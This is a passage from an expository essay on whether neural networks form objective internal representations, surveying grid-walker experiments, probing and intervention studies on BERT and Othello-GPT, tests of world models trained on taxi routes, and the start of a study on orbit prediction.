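| One, shared by both cells | Several | 2 | 1 |
| One, different for each cell | Several | 1 | 2 |
| One, shared | One, shared | 5 | 3 |
| One, different | One, different | 4 | 4 |
| Several | Several | 3 | 5 |
| Several | One, shared | 6 | 6 or 7 |
| Several | One, different | 7 | 6 or 7 |

As predicted, the codes were most systematic when the walker entered a cell one way and left it several ways. The network also generalised fully on these routes. In one of them, the walker always entered *A* by a step east and left it once in each of the four main directions. The network had therefore been trained to make only one prediction from each of its four codes for *A*, but it could make all four predictions correctly from any of them. The walker had taken each of these steps at some point. Chrisley and Holland left open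 whether the network could predict the result of a step the walker had never taken between two familiar cells.

Two of Chrisley and Holland's predictions failed. They expected that entering *A* and *B* by different moves would help separate their codes, but routes with a shared way in did better. They also expected the route with several ways in and several ways out to come third, but it came fifth. They suggest that systematicity depends more on agreement among the codes for one place than on differences between the codes for two places. The measure weights the two averages equally, so the several ways in must have reduced agreement within a place by more than the several ways out increased the difference between places.

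The second failure matters more for objectivity. The first requirement for a systematic code is that it stays the same however the walker reaches the place, but the most successful routes always entered *A* and *B* by the same move, so they tested this only by varying earlier steps. The route that did vary the last step scored poorly, even though it strongly favoured separating the two cells. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that exploring a place's surroundings helps a network tell it from a lookalike, but much weaker evidence that the network learned to recognise a place from any direction.

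Chrisley and Holland also noticed that, on one of the best routes, all the codes seemed to be systematic, even those for cells they hadn't planned for. But in their tree diagram, which groups codes by distance, the home cell's seven codes form two groups at opposite ends. One group comes from visits after which the walker went north, and the other from visits after which it went south or finished the route. This network may have had separate codes for "home, on the way north" and "home, on the way south", although the distance between codes is an unreliable guide to how they work. The experiment used only one route of each type and one arrangement of readings, so the exact ranking could depend on either.

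### How exploration shapes later networks

*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that varied exits matter. The researchers trained networks to predict the next position in a branching maze of 127 positions, and let them choose their own moves. They varied only how often each network stopped exploring and headed for a reward. Networks that explored more saw more of the branches, predicted the maze better, and developed more orderly internal states that followed its layout more closely.

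The researchers then trained the same kind of network on the recorded paths of real mice. Paths from mice that explored widely produced more orderly states than paths from mice that kept to a few places. However, the network's input identifies its current position, so it does not have to solve Holland's problem of telling apart two places that look identical.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such effects. If an agent's actions in a given situation vary too little, a model can predict accurately along the agent's usual paths but be much worse at predicting the effects of other actions. If the actions vary enough, and certain other conditions hold, learning to predict recovers the underlying state except for a possible rotation or reflection of the whole space. One condition is that each observation fully determines the state,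 which again excludes places that look alike.

Predicting accurately along one route can also require much less than an accurate model of the surroundings. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden switch with two positions and a noisy display. One action resets the switch at random, and the other leaves it alone. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each new reading of an untouched switch slightly changes the odds of each position. But if the agent never leaves the switch alone more than twice in a row, a finite number of states is enough to predict everything it will see. A researcher who studied such an agent's network might find a model that perfectly predicts what the agent sees but represents the switch poorly.

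### Learning space from movement and sensation

Chrisley and Holland gave their network some of its geometry, since "north" was the same input in every cell. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2019) describes a network that was given only the settings of three motors and the readings of the sensor they moved. The network had to predict the reading that a new motor setting would produce. The paper draws on the mathematician Henri Poincaré's suggestion that we learn about space from changes we can cancel by moving. If an object moves a metre away, for example, we can restore the view by moving a metre towards it.

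They compared three kinds of experience, with 50 runs of each:

- When the surroundings moved during each step, the network could not predict well. In a simple grid, its codes for motor settings had no consistent relation to the sensor's position.
- When the surroundings stayed still, nearby positions got nearby codes.
- When the surroundings stayed still during each step but moved between steps, the codes also captured relative distances.

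Before comparing codes with positions, the researchers fitted the best linear map from one to the other. The match is therefore in the layout of the positions, not their actual coordinates or scale.

Holland's problem arose again in a more realistic simulation, where an arm moved a camera around a room. When the room stayed still, the network could give the same code to distant positions that looked alike. Moving the room between steps solved this, because positions that look alike in one arrangement usually look different in another. The codes became more objective relative to appearances when the network received more varied views of the same positions.

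Chrisley and Holland thought that systematic codes resembled rats' place cells, and proposed modelling those cells next. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units to predict its next sensory reading from incomplete earlier readings and its own speed and turns. They never gave it its location. In one network, 307 units came to respond mainly at particular places, and 58 responded at points arranged in a regular triangular pattern, as "grid cells" do in a brain region next to the hippocampus. Over ten runs, the number of place-like units stayed close to 299, while the number of grid-like units averaged 30 and varied widely. But nearby places in this simulation have similar readings, so a unit that responds at only one place might be tracking the readings typical of that place. Its response alone doesn't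 make it a code for a location.

### How far ahead the predictions reach

Chrisley and Holland's measure covers only one step ahead. It would count the codes for two cells as equivalent if the cells and all their neighbours had the same readings, even if readings two steps away differed. They note that it could be extended to any number of steps.

In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained a larger network on random walks through rooms of 15 by 20 cells with only four different readings. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, and they made it compress its state at each step into one of 1,000 codes. They then built a map of the room from the order in which the codes occurred.

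One version learned to predict only the next reading, and it merged cells that had identical neighbours. Another learned to predict the next three readings for any three moves, and it mostly kept such cells apart. Both were about 99% accurate at predicting the next reading. But when the researchers used the maps to look for a shorter route between two points than the walker had taken, they found one in 7% of cases with the first map and in over 99% with the second. Accuracy at predicting the next reading is therefore weak evidence that a network has separate codes for separate places.

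Other networks are designed so that they can tell identical-looking places apart. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) describes a network that can have several internal states for the same reading. After training on walks alone, it gave identical-looking cells separate states in the right positions, and it recovered every link between neighbouring cells in all its test environments. For one room, however, the researchers set by hand how many states each reading could have, so they supplied some of the information about how many cells looked alike.

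Baltieri and colleagues treat two histories of moves and readings as leading to the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future readings, whatever the agent does next. This is functional equivalence with no limit on how many future readings count. A network whose states matched these states exactly would be as objective as possible relative to appearances, because its states would differ wherever further inputs could differ and nowhere else.

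Even this ideal would leave some facts about places undetermined, as the rings of two and four cells did. Suppose the 9 by 9 grid wraps around, so that nine steps east return the walker to its starting cell. An endless plane tiled with exact copies of the grid would give the same readings for every sequence of moves, so it would produce the same network.

Systematicity could still differ between the two worlds. A researcher would count the codes before and after the nine steps as codes for the same place in the first world but for different places in the second, where their agreement would lower the score. The difference comes entirely from the researcher's knowledge of the layout. A running count of tiles would give the network a different code in each copy, but this wouldn't help, because the measure compares only predicted readings, and those would still be the same. A high score can therefore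 establish objectivity relative to appearances, but the measure can't detect whether a code is about one cell rather than its exact duplicate.

Suppose an engineer secretly moves the walker from *A* to an exact copy of *A* in another tile. The network's predictions all remain correct. Its code is now wrong if it stands for the particular cell *A*, but correct if it stands for any cell with these readings around it. Chrisley and Holland deliberately left the causes of a code out of their definition of functional equivalence. Someone who thinks causes help determine content could put them back in and point out that visits to *A*, not its copy, shaped the code. But as in the ring of four cells, training never rewarded the network for telling the two apart.

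## Reading and altering the internal states of large networks

Chrisley and Holland's network used only five numbers for each place, so they could compare its codes one by one. A layer of a language model may have thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter for what, so researchers use probes and interventions.

### Grammatical number, step by step

Grammatical number is a good first case because anyone can check whether a subject is singular or plural, and the model's choice of verb depends on it. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. Their sentences had a clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", so the noun nearest the verb could mislead the model.

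At each layer, BERT has a vector of 768 numbers for each word. Hao and Linzen trained a linear probe on 4,000 of these vectors to separate singular subjects from plural ones. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of vectors. They removed everything along that direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had eight directions.

They then altered BERT's vectors while it processed new sentences. If **b**₁ to **b**₈ are the directions and λ₁ to λ₈ are a vector's coordinates along them, the altered vector is

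**h**′ = **h** − α(λ₁**b**₁ + … + λ₈**b**₈).

Suppose a sentence with a plural subject has a coordinate of 3 along one direction. Setting α to 1 changes the coordinate to 0, which erases the information. Setting α to 2 changes it to −3, which should make later layers process the subject as singular. Hao and Linzen got the largest effect with α at 5, which changes it to −12, four times as far from zero as it started.

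Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. After Hao and Linzen altered the vectors for every word at the eighth layer, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. A model that had lost all information about grammatical number would choose the wrong verb about half the time, while one with reversed information would nearly always do so. When Hao and Linzen altered only the subject's vector at that layer, BERT still chose the right verb 57.5% of the time, because other words can carry the same information, as the singular "admires" does in "The author that admires the teachers".

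An intervention could also change the output by damaging the network. To check for this, Hao and Linzen made the same change to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. A change along eight random directions raised perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the right word, by a factor of about 53.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) extends the result to larger models. Schiffman looked for directions along which activity both varies between sentences and strongly affects the choice of verb. In six language models, the largest with 32 billion connection strengths, a single direction in the late layers was enough to control that choice. Reversing the activity along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered one model's probability for "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised its probability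 for "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman had searched using only forms of "to be", but the reversal also affected other verbs, and one model wrote that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides".

Controlling a model through some state doesn't prove that the model needs that state. Schiffman also used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Reversing a small set of directions at the last word made the models favour "John", but removing those directions left most answers intact. The information was also present elsewhere in the models. Performance fell towards chance only when Schiffman also removed directions at the second "John".

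### When the model makes a mistake

In these experiments, researchers made the states wrong on purpose, but a representation should also be able to go wrong without such intervention. Harding proposed this in 2023 as a third criterion, alongside the information and use conditions. It requires only that the activity could in principle misrepresent the feature, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explains.

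Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a particular mistake is a misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A researcher uses the probe to check whether the model's state had the value for "plural". If it did, the researcher changes only that value to "singular". If the model now writes a singular verb, the wrong value probably caused the mistake.

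Experiments have found more than one kind of mistake. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to find when and where an older kind of language model lost track of whether the subject was singular or plural. When they used this information to adjust the model's states during difficult sentences, its accuracy rose considerably. This supports the view that the model erred because its states misrepresented the subject. But *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), which studied Basque, found that a model's state often contained the information it needed even when it chose the wrong word ending. In such cases, the model seems to have used the information incorrectly.

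The same difference appears in mathematics. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) traced many mistakes in school-level word problems to internal states that wrongly marked a quantity as needed or as ready to calculate. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote the first step of its solution. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), by contrast, probes could read both the correct answer and the model's own answer from its internal activity, even when the model's answer was wrong.

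Whether a state is wrong still depends on what it stands for. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", and the probe reads "singular". The state is wrong if it stands for the number of the subject, but right if it stands for the number of the nearest noun, in which case the model's mistake was using it to choose the verb. Switching the state to "plural" would produce "are" in either case, so the intervention can't show which of the two it stands for. Millière and Buckner therefore hold that the test can be used only once a theory of content has supplied a standard of correctness. A functional theory would favour the subject, because training rewarded the right verb, which agrees with the subject.

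Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the criteria. Harding had included it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but Yetman argues that neither explains anything alone. A person can get lost with an accurate map or arrive by luck with a bad one. This is a good reason not to require a record of mistakes before calling a state a representation. Mistakes are still useful evidence, though, because they often occur in cases where two things the state might represent differ, as with the keys and the cabinet.

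Whether a noun is singular or plural is usually a fact about the text, so a state that tracks it reliably is objective relative to appearances. The text sometimes leaves it open, as in "The sheep slept in the barn", where the writer may have had one sheep in mind or twenty. A state that represented how many sheep the writer meant could be wrong without any sign of it in the text. But "slept" is the same for one sheep or many, so tracking the difference wouldn't help a model predict this verb.

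### How to check that the probe isn't doing the work

A probe is itself a small learning system, so it might work out a feature that the network never did. For example, a network that merely copied its input forward would still contain everything a powerful enough probe needs. Besides testing the probe on examples left out of its training, researchers have three ways to check for this:

- *A simple probe:* they use a linear one, which can only add up weighted numbers.
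- *A baseline:* *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much a network's state adds to what a probe can already read from something simpler, such as the network's input.
- *A random network:* they train the same kind of probe on a network with random connection strengths, which still passes on some of its input.

The last of these was important in research on Othello-GPT, probably the best-known example of a world model in a language model.

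### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs that may be far away and may have changed colour many times.

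In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained networks to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which start with discs on them. The networks received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. One network learned from championship games, drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

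On games it had not seen, the network trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To test whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers trained another without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That network still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time.

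They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate found at any layer. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The probes do fairly well even on the untrained network, because its activity carries information about which squares appear in the list. But the nonlinear probe does far better on the trained networks, so it must be using something they learned.

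To find out whether the network used this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues gradually adjusted its activity until the probe read a different colour for one disc. They had to repeat this at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original colour by drawing on unaltered activity from earlier moves. In restoring the colour, the network had not noticed a mistake in the sense that Adams and Maher require.

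If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's eight most likely predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity unchanged. The intervention worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, for which the network could hardly have memorised suitable replies. On those boards, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

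### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right for up to 99.6% of squares, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" never got beyond about 75%. This is a simpler explanation for the poor results of the earlier linear probes, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

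Arithmetic shows why. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1, but a linear probe can't multiply *m* by *t*. It can only compute a weighted sum such as *um* + *vt* + *c*. This sum is *u* + *v* + *c* or −*u* − *v* + *c* for a black disc, and *u* − *v* + *c* or −*u* + *v* + *c* for a white one. Both pairs average *c*, so no cut-off can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other.

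A nonlinear probe can combine *m* and *t*, so the original probe presumably succeeded partly because it computed the colours itself. The network may never have represented the colours as such.

The right categories also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector at each layer, which produced 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors per position.

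The code for a disc depends on whose turn it is. If a black disc stays where it is for ten moves, its code alternates between "mine" and "yours" although nothing has happened to the disc. The colours themselves are not in the network's data, so this alternation does not show a lack of constancy, though it may look like one. If white always moved first and the four starting discs swapped colours, every game would produce the same list of moves. No one could tell from the lists that the first player's discs are black, just as no one could tell the size of the ring from a sequence of moves.

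The lists do show which discs belong to the player about to move, which determines the legal moves. The same probe works across games that reach their positions through different sequences of moves, so the network seems to use the same code where that helps it predict. A state that depends on a perspective can also be wrong. Someone who thinks a cup is on their left may be mistaken, even though the same cup would be on their right if they turned around.

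### Whether many local rules add up to a board

A transformer can't update the board after each move the way a person would, because it has a fixed number of layers and a game of Othello can have 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs have just changed colour, but they did not find how it works out the whole board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board even from a network with a single layer.

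Part of the answer seems to be that Othello-GPT relies on many small rules, each tied to a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit, found in an earlier study, that becomes active when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The unit then pushes the codes for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other units have to compensate.

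Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each unit's activity. In one layer, these questions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. The researchers then switched off the units whose rules matched one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal line of discs. For squares away from the centre, the network's probability for the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The units therefore do what their rules describe, but the network can usually predict the move in other ways too.

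The network may not always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, it often arrived at the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one at which a probe could read every square correctly. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so cruder methods may be enough. Yet altering the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average.

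Millière and Buckner take such findings as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a single, globally consistent method for working out the board. They also note that nobody has found the network playing out future moves internally. Both points are evidence that the network lacks a world model under demanding definitions of the term, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't represent board positions. On Burge's account, human vision also relies on assumptions that hold in ordinary surroundings and fail in others. Local rules can together produce a reliable internal state, though it may be less reliable on boards that none of the rules fits well.

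### What the board is for a system that never saw one

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as having an internal representation of the "external state of the board". It compares the discovery to finding that an uninvited listener who calls out legal moves during a game has arranged two kinds of seeds in the exact pattern of the players' discs. The seeds match a physical board, but there was no such board for Othello-GPT, because a program generated the 20 million random games.

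As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, a list of moves and the rules of Othello together determine exactly one position at each step. The "board" that the network tracks is this position. It doesn't appear directly in the input, but anyone with the moves and the rules can work it out.

Suppose the players in the seed story forget to turn over one disc, and their next few moves happen to be legal either way. The seeds now match the position that the rules require, not the discs on the table, so they are wrong only if they stand for the discs. No physical discs influenced the training of the network trained on random games, so there is little reason to think its states stand for any. Its states can be wrong about the position, but a complete list of the moves always settles whether they are.

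Othello-GPT is therefore strong evidence that training on sequences can produce states that are objective relative to appearances. But it can't show whether such states are also objective relative to things themselves, because each list of moves fits only one position. A better test would leave out some of the moves, such as every tenth one. The same list could then come from different positions, and the network's state could match one of them while the game was in another.

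### When a world model counts as learned

A probe may find a world model that was already present in the data. To rule this out, the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues that defines world models adds further conditions to its definition:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output.
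- It is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the model would predict.

The earlier cases differ in which of these conditions they meet. Othello-GPT's information about which squares are empty is not learned in this sense, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name is in the list. Its information about who owns each disc is learned, because it depends on the moves in a way that no weighted sum can capture. Grammatical number is probably not emergent just before the verb, because it can be read from the probabilities for "is" and "are". The unit in the review-reading network is causal, because the network wrote negative reviews when Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's activity at one value and positive reviews when they fixed it at another.

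Li and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to have at most *local* world models, which work only for some inputs. If they are right, we can ask whether a chatbot's states for a particular subject, such as cities, are objective, but no single answer will apply to all its states.

### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have applied these methods to study colours, places and dates in models trained on ordinary text. According to Li, Hopkins and colleagues, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT's activity for colours has a geometry related to that of CIELAB, a standard three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

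CIELAB therefore describes how colours appear to human eyes, not how surfaces reflect light. Two shirts that reflect light differently can still look identical in daylight, and they then share a point in the space, even though they may not match under a shop's lamps. A model's states could fit CIELAB perfectly without representing the difference between the shirts.

A language model's input, however, comes partly from human vision, since people write about colours as they see them. A state for "orange" could be right or wrong about how orange looks to people, and would then be objective relative to things themselves, where the things are human colour vision rather than shirts. The match alone doesn't establish this, because the model may have learned only which colour words occur together.

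The same alternative explanation applies to places and dates. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of language models. But Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography and many other things. They conclude that more work is needed to show that the models had learned the map in Li and colleagues' sense.

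Whether the map counts as learned depends on what we treat as the input. A language model receives "Paris" as an arbitrary token number, and a probe given only these numbers could memorise the locations of some cities but could not place any others. If a probe of the model's internal states can place cities that the researchers left out when fitting it, the model must have gained the information in training. But if we treat the entire training text as the input, much of the map may already be present in counts from that text. The 2026 work on symmetry in language statistics showed that such counts can produce this kind of map, so a probe's success alone doesn't show that a model has gone beyond them.

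Places that people tend to misjudge might be more informative. Reno, Nevada is further west than Los Angeles, although many people would guess the opposite. A model that tracked popular belief rather than geography would put Reno to the east. The difference is under two degrees of longitude, which may be smaller than a probe's error, so a test would need many such pairs. It would also need an intervention on the map, to find out whether the model uses it to answer questions about direction.

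### Probable, improbable and impossible events

How likely a sentence is to appear in text can differ from how likely the event it describes is to happen. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have a separate internal state for the likelihood of the event. The paper distinguished probable events (chilling a drink with ice), improbable ones (with snow), impossible ones (with fire) and inconceivable ones (with "yesterday").

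They recorded a model's activity as a vector at the full stop of each of two sentences that differed only in the category of the event, then subtracted one vector from the other. Averaging many such differences gave a direction for each pair of categories. To classify two new sentences, they checked which sentence's vector extended further along that direction.

The researchers derived the directions from one set of sentences, in which the impossible events broke the laws of physics. They then tested the directions on other sets, which included biological impossibilities, such as someone about to be born with two wings. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions classified events at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. Results for smaller models were mixed.

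Some of the test sentences were deliberately misleading. For example, a traveller could fund scientific research, though it would be odd, and a microscope couldn't. But the word "microscope" fits better with the other words in the sentence. In such pairs, sentence probabilities systematically favoured the wrong sentence, while the directions did well. This is good evidence that the models' states capture more than which words go together.

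Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. The table compares some of the results for one model, Gemma-2-9B, with predictions based on sentence probability.

| Someone is about to … | Prediction from directions | Prediction from sentence probability | People who answered "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
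| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The evidence that models use these states is weaker. When Lepori and colleagues pushed two models' internal states along the directions as the models wrote, the sentences generally became stranger in the expected order. Pushed towards the improbable, one model wrote about protecting a garden with a "giant inflatable" instead of a fence. But a push towards the inconceivable sometimes had little effect, and the other model still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

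The states might track what can happen or what people believe can happen. The two differ in the row about five days. People have stayed awake for more than ten days, so almost half of the participants were wrong. But the model's 67% doesn't show which of the two the states track, because the researchers fitted the predictions to people's answers, and the scale therefore already reflects popular opinion.

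Lepori and colleagues suggest testing models on controlled violations of physics. It would also be useful to test them on events that sound impossible but aren't. For example, "Someone boiled the water using ice" describes a real classroom demonstration, in which ice on a sealed flask of hot water condenses the steam, which lowers the pressure and makes the water boil. If a model's internal state classed many such events as improbable rather than impossible, even where most people call them impossible, it would be hard to argue that the state tracked only popular opinion.

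## What behaviour shows about what is represented

Probes and interventions require access to a network's internal activity, which the companies behind the leading language models rarely give to outsiders. Most people who test these models can examine only the models' answers. Correct answers to familiar questions are weak evidence about what a system represents, because systems that work very differently inside can give the same answers.

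*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. A move is legal if the column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because every column stays open for most of the game.

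Vafa and colleagues prove that if a system's next-step predictions are right in every position, it also accepts exactly the legal sequences of moves. But a system can be right in nearly every position without coming close to representing the board. They describe two positions that allow the same next moves and share an enormous number of legal 29-move sequences, although a particular four-move sequence is legal from only one of them. A test is more informative if systems with different internal states would produce different results on it, for instance because it covers several moves ahead, creates an unfamiliar situation or sets a new task.

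### Two tests on taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The pick-up and drop-off points came from real rides, but a program worked out the routes between them from a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of turns, such as "north" or "south-west". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

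They gave each network two tests:

- *Compression:* if two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, does the network accept the same continuations after both?
- *Distinction:* if two routes end in different situations, does the network accept the right continuations after one and reject them after the other?

A network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in the continuation a probability above 1%. The tests resemble Chrisley and Holland's two requirements for a systematic code, but the tests need only a network's outputs.

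Suppose a town has one street with five corners, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and every taxi starts at corner 1. The routes "east" and "east, east, west" both end at corner 2. If a network accepts "east, east, east" after one of these routes but not the other, it fails the compression test.

The route "east, east" ends at corner 3. A taxi can go either way from corner 2 or corner 3, so the possible next turns are the same at both. Among continuations of up to three turns, only "east, east, east" is possible from corner 2 but not from corner 3. To pass the distinction test, a network has to accept that continuation after "east" and reject it after "east, east".

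A pair of routes scores 1 for compression if the network treats their continuations alike, and 0 otherwise. Distinction has two scores: recall, the share of real differences that the network's answers reflect, and precision, the share of differences in its answers that are real.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
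| Shortest | almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, on altered maps | almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks were excellent by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever the routes allowed it. The map still contained impossible streets, such as one labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was itself wrong, and that the impossible streets were not just the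 result of occasional errors.

The weakness caused failures in practice when Vafa and colleagues added detours, replacing some of a network's chosen turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes that long (0.99³⁸) would contain no detour. So if the test routes were of similar length, the network failed on nearly every route that had a detour. The random-walk network still produced 74% valid routes when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

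Of the two versions of Othello-GPT, only the one trained on random games did well on the same tests. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues settled the answer, but it scored only 0.21 for compression when different sets of clues left the same arrangements open.

### A faithful map behind the mistakes

Later networks did better on the taxi tests. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks for six passes through the random walks instead of one. A standard transformer then scored 0.65 for compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time when random detours replaced 75% of its turns. A network that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 for compression and produced valid routes 95% of the time. The setups differ, so these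 figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that learning to predict several turns at once improves compression in networks trained on shortest routes.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a much better map inside the original random-walk network than its behaviour suggested. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy, from one layer's activity, that the taxi was there. To check that the network used this information, they altered its activity so that the taxi's represented position moved to another intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. When they used the representations of random intersections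 instead, it chose that turn in 8% of cases.

The network failed because it sometimes represented the wrong intersection as its current location. It stores the codes for thousands of intersections in relatively few dimensions, so they overlap. When a journey has already been long but the destination is still far away, the code for the current intersection becomes weak, and the code for a different one can become stronger. Such situations made up 5.4% of the states in the map-drawing test but only 0.1% of those in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct code throughout each journey, the share of journeys without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

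A network can get a low compression score even when it represents the correct intersection. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 had failed the test. In every pair, the network represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes, and errors arose only during the continuation. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still represented the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases.

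Behaviour can hide errors as well as abilities. The network has similar codes for intersections with the same legal turns, so when it confuses two intersections, its next turn is often still legal. An observer who saw only the turns would not notice that it had misrepresented its position.

The behavioural tests still detected an important difference. The network trained on shortest routes did badly on them, and Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections as accurately from its activity. A high score is also still good evidence of objectivity relative to appearances, because a network could hardly treat many different routes to a place alike, many turns ahead, unless they led to similar internal states.

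Even a perfect score would show only that the network's answers fit the map the program used to compute the routes. If that map showed a closed street as open, the network would learn the mistake, and no route in its training or tests would reveal it.

### Predicting orbits and representing forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's explanation.

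Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It predicted the orbits in new systems almost perfectly. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeated each planet's last position.

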